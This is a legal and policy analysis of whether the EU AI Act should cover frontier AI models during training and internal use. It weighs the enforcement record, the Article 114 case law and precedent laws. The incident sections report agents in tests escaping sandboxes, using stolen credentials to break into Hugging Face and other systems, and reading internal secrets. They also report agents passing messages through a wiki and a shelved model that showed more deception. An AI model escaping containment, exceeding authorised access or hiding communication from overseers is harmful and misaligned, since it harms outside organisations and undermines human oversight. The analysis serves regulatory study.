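According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the AI Office used its first requests, on 24 August, to ask some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

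The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler reports that it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, although availability there affects which models the Act covers (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

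dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

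On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could begin that month. There was no public sign by then that the Commission had evaluated a model, ordered a provider to make changes or imposed a fine under these rules.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office is also small. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

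New duties would add to this workload. If 15 developers each filed a report on internal use every quarter, the AI Office would receive 60 a year. With two people spending two weeks on each, reading them would take about five full-time staff, or an eighth of the unit. Checking the reports would probably take much longer, since METR's test of part of Anthropic's systems took three weeks. Extending the Act without adding staff could therefore leave the AI Office with less time to investigate the documents it receives.

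### Models the AI Office does not know about

Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator cannot ask about a model it does not know exists, and more staff would not solve that problem. The AI Office could ask OpenAI about its internal-only research model because the attack on Hugging Face was public and OpenAI had disclosed the model's role. If Osprey damaged only Larkfield's own systems, outsiders might never hear of it.

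Supporters of enforcement could answer that the AI Office should ask every provider for a list of its models above 10^25 FLOP, including unreleased ones. Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer. Larkfield is a provider because it sells its model Heron in the EU. Larkfield might reply that Osprey has nothing to do with Heron. The AI Office could respond that it needs the list to decide whether Larkfield should have notified it of Osprey under Article 52. This seems a reasonable use of the power, and the request would take little effort.

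The approach has limits, though. A developer that sells nothing in the EU might not be a provider, and could then ignore the question. Even a cooperative company can hand over only what it has, and without a duty to assess Osprey, Larkfield may never have written a risk assessment. A list also covers only the models that exist on the day the company replies. If Larkfield finished another model a week later, the AI Office would have to ask again, whereas a standing duty would require Larkfield to report it.

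Whistleblowers and the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to risky models, might reveal some of what companies leave out, but only once someone has noticed the danger.

Supporters of extending the Act can also object to the delay from waiting for a court ruling before proposing an amendment. If Larkfield challenged a decision about Osprey in court, a final judgment could take years, and the amendment would take longer still. The Commission could instead bring cases now and draft an amendment at the same time.

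### Which results would justify an amendment

Lagodinsky's test for an update was whether the research exemption proves too broad. That and other results of enforcement would help to settle the matter:

| Result | What it would mean for an amendment |
|---|---|
| The Court of Justice rules that a model used only inside a company is not on the market | Duties on internal models would need an amendment |
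| The Commission drops a case because a research exemption covers the test | Legislators would have to narrow the exemption or accept the gap |
| A provider lawfully refuses to list its unreleased models | The notification duty would need to cover them expressly |
| The Commission orders changes to an unreleased model, and the order survives a court challenge | The Act already works for at least some internal use, so the case for an amendment would be weaker |
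| The AI Office lacks the staff to pursue a case | The EU would need to spend more on enforcement, and the legal question would stay open |

A fine for a late reply or a copyright breach would not show whether the Act covers internal use. Even a successful case against OpenAI or Anthropic might not settle that question if the Commission relied only on their duties for released models. The legal basis the Commission cites in any formal investigation will therefore be more informative than the size of a fine.

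A lack of cases would be harder to interpret. It could mean that developers handle their internal models safely, or that the AI Office never hears about the models they handle unsafely.

Some gaps are already clear before enforcement. The Act does not cover a model whose use and output both stay in California, for example, and enforcement cannot give the Commission powers over such a model. Enforcement can still clarify how far the Act extends to models used in European offices.

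## What the incidents of 2026 show about risk before release

All the proposals to extend the AI Act assume that a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe as the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out on their own. The incident made it harder for sceptics to call the evidence contrived, as they could when the known cases were of models cheating in tests and nobody outside the test was harmed.

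### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in July the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities.

Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a version with more safeguards. The other, which had the "broadest confirmed role", was a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The company never meant to release it and let only a few staff use it.

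On 8 July agents running on these models reached the internet and began looking for answers to their test tasks, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but many continued because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. The attack did not improve their scores.

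The main victims were Hugging Face and the users whose private data the agents copied. The agents also broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform, and used someone's account at another company to store files. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and note that nobody was physically injured.

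OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with a spreadsheet task it cannot finish offline tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Other agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI fixes the weaknesses it has found and resumes testing |
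| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

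The events in May matter because they happened during training, on ordinary tasks. The July intrusion could be treated as a hazard of hacking tests, since it came from one with safeguards removed, but the first agents to look for a way out were trying to fill in a spreadsheet or find a protein database. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. The harm in May was slight, but the events show that a model can affect outsiders before anyone tests it for dangerous abilities.

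### When the EU was told, and under which provision

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). OpenAI linked its incident to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, so by this account the Commission heard within about a day. That would meet the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, if it applied. But the officials did not name a legal provision, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to inform the Commission or did so voluntarily.

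In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and he reads the reporting duty as applying only to models on the market. He considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

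Article 2(8)'s exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes this incident because it involved Hugging Face's real servers. MLex reported that it was unclear how this real-world exception applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Article 3(57) weakens the argument because it defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial. A court might still decide that the testing exemption does not cover an intrusion into another company's systems.

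The Commission appears to think that the Act applies before a model's release. In a statement reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it repeated its position that duties on systemic risk begin with pre-training. According to Soares, the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required after the company's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Such a report would be required only if the Act covers at least some incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as failures of risk assessment despite the research exemption, according to Stanciuc. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had yet to agree on how the AI Office could use its powers over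 a model before its release.

The Commission may not need to settle this for the Hugging Face incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI was already its provider, and the Commission could rely on OpenAI's duties for that model alone. OpenAI could object that the version in the test differed from the one it sold, but the Commission generally treats versions of a model as one model. This argument would be one way to reach Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion that developers had to report this incident but may not have to report the next. The Commission could not use it if only unreleased models had been involved.

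### Incidents at other developers and in other settings

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported that Anthropic had attributed this to a misconfiguration, though press accounts often describe it as an escape like OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed a similar error by the testing company Irregular, which had left agents connected to the internet. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, using guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. These cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's escape that models can defeat containment, but they are just as relevant to whether testing can harm outsiders, since the organisations had not agreed to take part.

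A fourth case caused no measurable harm. Over two months, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the incident did not clearly involve either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but a spokesman would not say when, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil.

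The longest known delay in telling a government about an incident was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The case is mainly evidence about disclosure, because for up to three months the authority responsible for the portal could not check for itself what the agent had done.

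### A pause and a shelved model

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed some of its frontier training and promised more isolated test environments. Less than four weeks after publishing these plans, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

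OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

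Opponents of new duties can cite both decisions as evidence that a developer will stop without a regulator's order when its own tests find a problem. Supporters can reply that the decisions were entirely OpenAI's, and that OpenAI also set the standard that Astra failed. A developer's staff may also still have access to a shelved model, even though customers do not. Under rules that depend on release, a developer could therefore have fewer duties for a model that fails its safety tests than for one that passes.

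### How much developers use their own models

Staff may use a model for weeks or months before the public can, as happened with GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Companies have also rapidly increased the amount of work they give their models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

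That is at least a 26-fold rise in six months, but the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" still meant working under human supervision. The figure also covers only one company, and Claude models that customers can buy may have done much of the work.

Most importantly, the estimate measures exposure to risk, not harm. If agents do a quarter of a company's research, they have more opportunities to make a damaging change, and people have less time to check each one. But agents could do a large share of the research without causing any incidents. The test incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents cause incidents in internal use either, because testers remove safeguards and set tasks that invite hacking, while staff mostly give agents ordinary work under monitoring. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the monitoring it uses for its public products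 would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. However, staff may give an agent legitimate access to code and training systems that a test agent would first have to break into.

### The sceptics' reading

A sceptic can accept these facts and still doubt that they justify new law. The known damage was modest. The causes included misconfigured tests, a shared service with too much access and an alert that staff did not escalate, all familiar security failures with known remedies. Developers test for dangerous abilities to prevent harm after release, so a law that made testing slower or more embarrassing could leave everyone less safe.

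The last point is the most important, though it depends on how legislators draft the duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment triggers reporting, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

The sceptical reading is less convincing about voluntary disclosure. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to describe it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, which also presents its own failures as an industry-wide problem. There are some outside checks. Hugging Face detected the attack independently, the security firm CrowdStrike reviewed OpenAI's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety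 organisation, investigated the models' behaviour. But the wiki and Medicare cases show that a company can fail to notice an incident, or know of one long before those affected hear of it. A developer with no published incidents may have looked less hard, so the cases cannot be used to rank companies or to estimate how often such incidents happen.

The evidence is therefore strongest for testing, where outsiders suffered real intrusions. It is weaker for training, where the confirmed effects on outsiders were small, and for routine staff use, where the argument relies more on growing exposure. None of these incidents caused the catastrophic harm that some proposals aim to prevent, but they show models using abilities that could cause greater damage elsewhere.

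### What earlier duties would have changed

The proposed duties would have affected each case differently. The judgements below are estimates, because nobody can know how a company or regulator would have acted.

| Case | Notice before training | Reporting of internal use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Little effect without a stopping rule | Could have revealed the May escapes before July | Might have prevented it through conditions on security |
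| Anthropic's and Google's tests | No effect | Could have revealed them sooner | Might have prevented them if inspectors checked the test set-up |
| German wiki | No effect | Could have revealed it sooner, once OpenAI knew | Might have shortened it through limits on internet access |
| Medicare | No effect | Could have revealed it sooner, though not directly to Australia | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's September pause | No effect | Would have told the regulator why training stopped | Might have required offline training earlier |
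| GPT-6.1 Astra | Would have shown only that the model was planned | Would have revealed the test results and any continued staff use | OpenAI blocked the release itself |

The AI Office would have learned from a basic notice before training how much compute OpenAI planned to use for the research model, but not how the model would behave. If the notice had also included a binding safety plan in which OpenAI promised to halt whenever a model gained unauthorised internet access, the company would have had to stop on 26 May, 46 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

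A duty to report internal use might also have worked, but only with the right trigger. Few staff used the research model, so a duty that began with "extensive" use might never have applied. A quarterly summary for April to June would have been due at about the time of the attack. Under the 14-day rule that Delaney and colleagues propose for updates, a safety case that relied on isolation would have failed on 26 May, and the AI Office could have had a report by 9 June, leaving a month for questions. However, the people who saw the escape in May did not convey its significance to the leaders who handled the July outage, and OpenAI could not have reported what its responsible staff did not know. A legal deadline might have helped most by making OpenAI build a reliable way to pass such warnings to its leaders.

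The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws in California, New York and Illinois required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American laws would not cover the wiki case either. An EU clause that copied those definitions would miss most of the incidents of 2026. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers instead report events that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields or security failures, even if no harm results.

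In the Medicare incident, even a prompt report to the Commission would not have automatically reached the Australian government. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where a confidentiality arrangement exists. The time a report would have saved also depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach.

Of the three, only a licence could have barred the research model's training outright, but the regulator would have had little reason to refuse one in advance. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses, which an inspector would probably have missed too. An inspector might still have objected to giving test agents a shared service that could reach the internet, and OpenAI removed that service from the environment after the attack. A binding security standard for training and testing could have required the same change without a licence.

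OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days and still released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This suggests that a large developer can tolerate an interruption of that length when it has found a specific fault. It is weaker support for a 30-day wait before every large run, when there may be no fault to fix.

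## Whether internal-market law can support the extensions

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU has only the powers that member states gave it in the treaties, so each law needs a legal basis in a specific treaty article. The Court of Justice can annul a law that lacks one, even if the law is useful and the evidence of risk is strong.

No treaty article mentions AI. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, a paper on digital finance law, notes that the EU has no digital competence and calls the role of Article 114 "quasi-monopolistic". Article 114 lets the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Almost all of the AI Act rests on it. The Act's second basis, Article 16, concerns personal data and supports rules such as the limits on police use of facial recognition.

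A duty to report a training run has little to do with personal data, so an amendment would need to rely on Article 114. The Digital Omnibus seems to have done the same, since the Council of the European Union's February draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites only Article 114.

While the Act was a proposal, the Council's lawyers considered whether it also needed a legal basis in police cooperation. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis is not justified* quotes their opinion that the Act's main objective was the internal market, and that other objectives were "only indirectly and incidentally linked" to it. That reasoning suits a rule on products but is harder to apply to a model that nobody will ever sell.

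### What the Court requires

The leading case is *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98). In 1998 the EU used what is now Article 114 to adopt a directive banning almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany argued that the real aim was public health, an area in which the treaties excluded harmonisation. In October 2000 the Court annulled the whole directive.

The judgment holds that Article 114 gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must "genuinely have as its object" better conditions for that market. Differences between national laws and an "abstract risk" of obstacles to trade are not enough to justify one. The legislature may act against future obstacles, but only if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them.

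The Court then examined each part of the ban. The EU could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, because national rules were getting stricter and would probably have stopped some magazines from crossing borders. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those items, so the EU could not justify that part. The EU can also act against distortions of competition, but only if they are appreciable. Differences in national sponsorship rules could cause sports events to move between countries, which might have justified banning some sponsorship but not all advertising.

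Two other points in the judgment help supporters of an extension. If there is a real market problem, public health can be a decisive factor in how the EU solves it, and the same reasoning should apply to AI safety. A law may also include provisions that do not themselves help trade, if they are needed to stop companies from getting around those that do.

Later judgments gave the legislature more room. In *Data Retention* (C-301/06), Ireland challenged a directive that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for at least six months, on the ground that its purpose was to fight crime. The Court upheld the legal basis in 2009. JURIST's *Europe court dismisses challenge to data retention directive* (2009) quotes the Court's finding that differences between national rules would directly affect the market and that this effect would foreseeably grow. Out-Law News reports that the Court thought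 it "entirely foreseeable" that countries without such rules would adopt them.

*Vodafone* (C-58/08) concerned EU price caps on mobile roaming. According to Solicitors Journal, the companies argued that national rules did not differ because all were equally weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the caps. According to its *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), governments were under pressure to lower prices and appeared likely to do so in different ways.

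In *United Kingdom v European Parliament* (C-217/04, 2006), known as the ENISA case, the European Court of Justice upheld the creation of an EU cybersecurity agency that only gave advice. The Court allowed the legislature discretion over how to harmonise laws, particularly in technically complex fields, but required the agency's tasks to be closely linked to existing harmonised laws.

The most helpful case for supporters of duties on unreleased models is the European Court of Justice's *Osterreichischer Rundfunk & Ors* (2003) (C-465/00). Austrian law required public bodies to disclose the names and pay of their best-paid staff, and the Court held that the EU's data protection directive applied even to this domestic matter. The Court reasoned that a law based on Article 114 does not need an actual link with free movement in every situation it covers, because requiring one would make the law's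 limits uncertain.

That ruling has a limit, because nobody in the case disputed that the directive as a whole served the market. It allows a law with a proven market purpose to cover some purely internal situations, but it cannot supply the purpose. An extension of the AI Act would therefore have to satisfy these conditions:

1. National laws on the matter differ, or are likely to.
2. The differences would obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition.
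3. The new duty is designed to prevent this, or to stop companies from circumventing a rule that does.
4. If the law covers situations with no link to trade, it has a genuine market purpose as a whole.

In practice the Court seldom annuls a law on this ground. Weatherill, in *Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising*, calls judicial control "largely ineffective" and argues that lawmakers use the case law as a guide to what to write in the preamble. Wolters Kluwer's *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* notes that the EU regularly uses Article 114 in areas mainly about democracy, such as media freedom. But in the telecoms cases the legislature could point to existing national laws or to real pressure for new ones, and it would have less evidence of either for a law on frontier training.

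### Whether national rules on frontier training are likely

No EU country appears to require developers to notify a regulator of a training run, report on internal use or obtain a licence. Italy passed a general AI law in 2025, but it expressly adds no obligations beyond the AI Act's for AI systems or general-purpose models. The laws in California and New York do not help justify the extensions under Article 114, because that article concerns differences between member states.

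The Act itself rests on modest evidence. Recital 3, quoted in Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, states only that some member states "have already explored" national rules and that diverging rules may fragment the market. Marusvić concludes that the Act relies on preventing obstacles to trade, not on removing distortions of competition. The Court also requires little detail. In *Inuit II* (C-398/13 P), it held that a preamble need only describe the general situation and need not name the countries whose laws cause the problem.

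Even so, the claim that member states have "explored" national rules has to be true. For an amendment on frontier training, good evidence would be a draft bill in one or two countries, or ministers publicly considering national rules after the incidents of 2026. Without such evidence, the risk of divergence would be close to the abstract risk that the Court rejected in *Tobacco Advertising*.

The AI Act may itself be one reason national laws are missing. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is to displace national rules. The Act covers almost all AI systems but imposes duties on only a fraction of them. Recital 1 states that the Act prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the Act authorises the restriction.

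Harmonisation is usually justified by actual or likely differences between national rules, which are hard to show for training. If the Act already bars national rules on training, they cannot lawfully diverge. If it does not, because Article 2(8) leaves development before release outside its scope, governments are free to legislate but have shown little interest in doing so.

The Court's judgment in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17) offers an answer to the first half of the puzzle. The EU tightened its firearms directive after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and the Czech government objected that the changes served public safety and not the market. The Court upheld the changes in 2019. Once the EU has harmonised an area under Article 114, it can adapt the law to new circumstances or new knowledge, even if the original law has already removed the obstacles to trade. The legislature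 could treat the Hugging Face intrusion as new knowledge about models that the Act already regulates.

The argument is strongest for models that are bound for the market, or that the Act already covers on Pistillo's preferred reading. It is weaker for a model outside the Act, because regulating it would extend the law to a new subject. The firearms directive already covered gun ownership before the EU tightened it. By contrast, Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), provides for harmonised rules only for "the placing on the market" of general-purpose models. Legislators would have to rewrite this statement of purpose as well as the definitions.

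### How each proposal fares

The Court has never ruled on a duty that begins with AI training. The assessments in this part extend its reasoning from other fields, and a court could reasonably disagree with them.

Notification before training is the easiest extension to defend. If Larkfield intends to sell its planned model, Kestrel, in the EU, the AI Office will have to supervise the model from the day of release, and early notice lets the office prepare. The change would also only bring forward the deadline in an existing market rule, the duty to notify in Article 52.

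If Larkfield intends to keep Kestrel internal, the model has no direct link to the market. But companies change their plans. OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it, and another developer might decide to sell a model it had built for its own staff. If the duty depended on intentions at the start of training, a developer could avoid it by postponing the decision to release. Covering all models above the threshold would prevent this and give the rule clear limits, which mattered to the Court in the Austrian case. A notification duty should therefore survive a legal challenge even for models that a developer never sells, provided the notice stays short.

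Internal-market law also provides good support for requiring developers to report on their internal use of a model they later sell. Larkfield's engineers used Heron for three months before its release, and what they learned about its behaviour bears directly on whether it is safe to sell.

Osprey is a closer case because Larkfield never sells it. The best argument for a duty is that the Act already regulates a company's own use of AI systems under Article 114. Adding a duty on the model inside the system would be a small extension. Osprey may also affect the market indirectly. If it writes software that Larkfield sells, strict national rules on internal models would raise production costs for developers based in that country.

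The Court gives weight to differences in production costs. In *Tobacco Advertising*, it contrasted the remote effects of advertising rules with the cost differences that had led the EU to harmonise rules on pollution from titanium dioxide factories. Those rules governed how companies made a product, not the product itself.

However, a distortion of competition has to be appreciable, and reporting costs little compared with the computing for a frontier model, so it is difficult to argue that different national reporting rules would meet that test. Supporters would do better to rely on obstacles to trade and the need to prevent circumvention. On those grounds, a reporting duty on Osprey is defensible if Larkfield uses the model to make or run products for the EU market. The duty is harder to defend if Osprey is used only for studies that lead to no product, because it then begins to resemble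 the ban on tobacco advertising on parasols and ashtrays.

For licensing, the cost argument instead supports EU action. A national licensing requirement that left Larkfield's cluster idle for weeks would be expensive, so an actual difference between national licensing laws would distort competition appreciably. If France required a licence and Ireland did not, developers would have a strong reason to train in Ireland, and the EU could adopt a common procedure in response.

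But no member state has a licensing law of its own, so an EU licence would create an obstacle where none exists. The Court made a similar criticism of the tobacco directive, which would have extended a restriction from some countries to all of them. It also objected that the directive did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. A licensing law would need to offer developers something in return, such as a single licence valid throughout the EU and a ban on additional national conditions. With those features and some evidence that national licences were coming, internal-market law could probably support licensing for models bound for the market.

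Licensing is the proposal least likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers models that a developer never sells. Supporters could again argue that companies might otherwise pretend to have no plans to sell, but the EU could deal with that more simply by banning the sale of models trained without a licence.

### Laws that already regulate research and production

Supporters can point to other EU laws that apply before anyone sells a product. The legal basis of each is in its opening lines:

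| Law | Legal basis | What it controls before any sale |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2010/63 on animals used in science | Article 114 | Each research project needs prior authorisation |
| Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) | Articles 114 and 168(4)(c), the latter on the safety of medicines | Each trial of a medicine needs prior authorisation |
| REACH (1907/2006), on chemicals | Article 95 EC, now Article 114 | Manufacturers must register substances, including some that they use up on site |
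| Directive 2001/18 on releasing genetically modified organisms | Article 95 EC, now Article 114 | Experimental releases, such as field trials, need prior consent |
| Directive 2009/41 on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms | Article 175(1) EC, now Article 192, on the environment | Laboratories must notify their work, and need consent for the riskiest kinds |

The animal research directive is the best precedent for licensing. It covers basic research with no product in view, and a national authority must normally decide on each project within 40 working days. Its first recital ties it to the internal market on the ground that national rules on animal experiments had come to differ, which could hinder trade in products whose development involved such experiments. An EU law on training runs could be justified in almost the same words, except that national rules on training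 runs do not yet differ. When the directive was adopted in 2010, EU countries had regulated animal research in different ways for more than twenty years.

The Clinical Trials Regulation also covers trials by universities and other non-commercial sponsors. But it has a second legal basis, on safety standards for medicines, which has no equivalent for AI. This makes the regulation a weaker precedent for relying on Article 114 alone.

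REACH, which was adopted under the predecessor of Article 114, contains two rules that closely resemble the proposed extensions. A company that makes a chemical and turns it into another on the same site must register the first chemical once it makes at least one tonne a year, even if it never sells that chemical. Larkfield does something comparable when it uses Osprey to generate training data for a model that it sells. REACH also exempts product-oriented research from registration for five years, but the company must notify the EU's chemicals agency and normally wait two weeks before it starts production.

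The directive on contained use of modified microbes gives opponents a good counterexample. A laboratory that keeps such microbes sealed in is a close parallel to a developer that keeps a model on isolated servers. Legislators based that directive on the EU's environmental powers, but they used the internal-market basis for the companion directive on releasing organisms into the environment. This suggests that they distinguished containment from trade, though not strictly, because the release directive also covers field trials where no sale is planned.

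The EU could hardly regulate frontier models under its environmental powers. Environmental policy includes protecting human health, but a model that steals passwords does not harm the environment in any ordinary sense. The treaty article on civil protection covers disasters but rules out harmonising national laws, and the Court held in *Tobacco Advertising* that the EU cannot use another article to get around such an exclusion.

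The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity (2022/2555), which also rests on Article 114, requires companies in important sectors to manage risks to their own networks and report serious incidents, even if those networks are not part of anything they sell. It is a closer precedent for a duty on internal deployment than the laws on research are. But the companies it covers generally offer goods or services on the market, whereas an AI developer could in theory keep all its models for its own use.

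None of these laws would bind the Court, which judges a law's legal basis by that law's aim and content, not by the basis legislators chose for similar laws. Most of them have also never been challenged on this point. They show that a law based on Article 114 can include a duty on research or production, but not that the Court would accept such a duty for AI.

### Proportionality and the level of government

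A law with a sound legal basis must also be proportionate: it must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. In *Vodafone*, several facts helped persuade the Court that the caps on roaming charges were proportionate. Before proposing them, the Commission had exhaustively studied the alternatives and estimated their economic effects. The average roaming call cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the wholesale cost of providing it. The caps were also temporary.

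The Commission has no comparable study for frontier training, so an amendment would need a new impact assessment comparing at least notification, reporting and licensing. An expiry date would help too, since the Court noted in the ENISA case that the agency was temporary and that the EU would evaluate it before deciding whether to extend its term.

Licensing is the hardest to justify under this test, because a court would ask whether a milder rule could achieve the same result. A developer could propose notification combined with a power for the AI Office to stop a dangerous run, and the Commission would have to explain why that was not enough. It could answer that thieves may copy the weights before anyone intervenes, but that risk supports strict security standards more directly than it supports requiring a licence for every run.

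Subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim adequately themselves, is easier to satisfy. A model trained in one country can attack computers in another within seconds, few national regulators have the staff to assess it, and the AI Office already supervises the companies concerned. If national parliaments cast a third of their votes against a proposal on this ground, the Commission must review it but may keep it unchanged.

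### Freedom of research and freedom to do business

The Data Retention Directive shows that a valid legal basis does not protect a law from other challenges. The 2009 judgment dealt only with the treaty basis. EU Law Radar describes a separate privacy case that the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland was pursuing at the time. On 8 April 2014 the Court struck the directive down for violating fundamental rights. According to *EU Data Retention Directive*, a report from the US Library of Congress, the judgment made the directive void from the start. One of the directive's faults was that it did not require a court or independent authority to review requests for access to the data.

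For frontier training, the relevant rights are in Articles 13 and 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit either right if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

Article 16 of the EU Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, is unlikely to stop any of the proposals by itself. In *Sky Österreich* (C-283/11), the Court accepted that public authorities can limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. Refusing a licence would be a more serious interference than requiring a report, but companies in banking, medicines and aviation already operate under similar rules.

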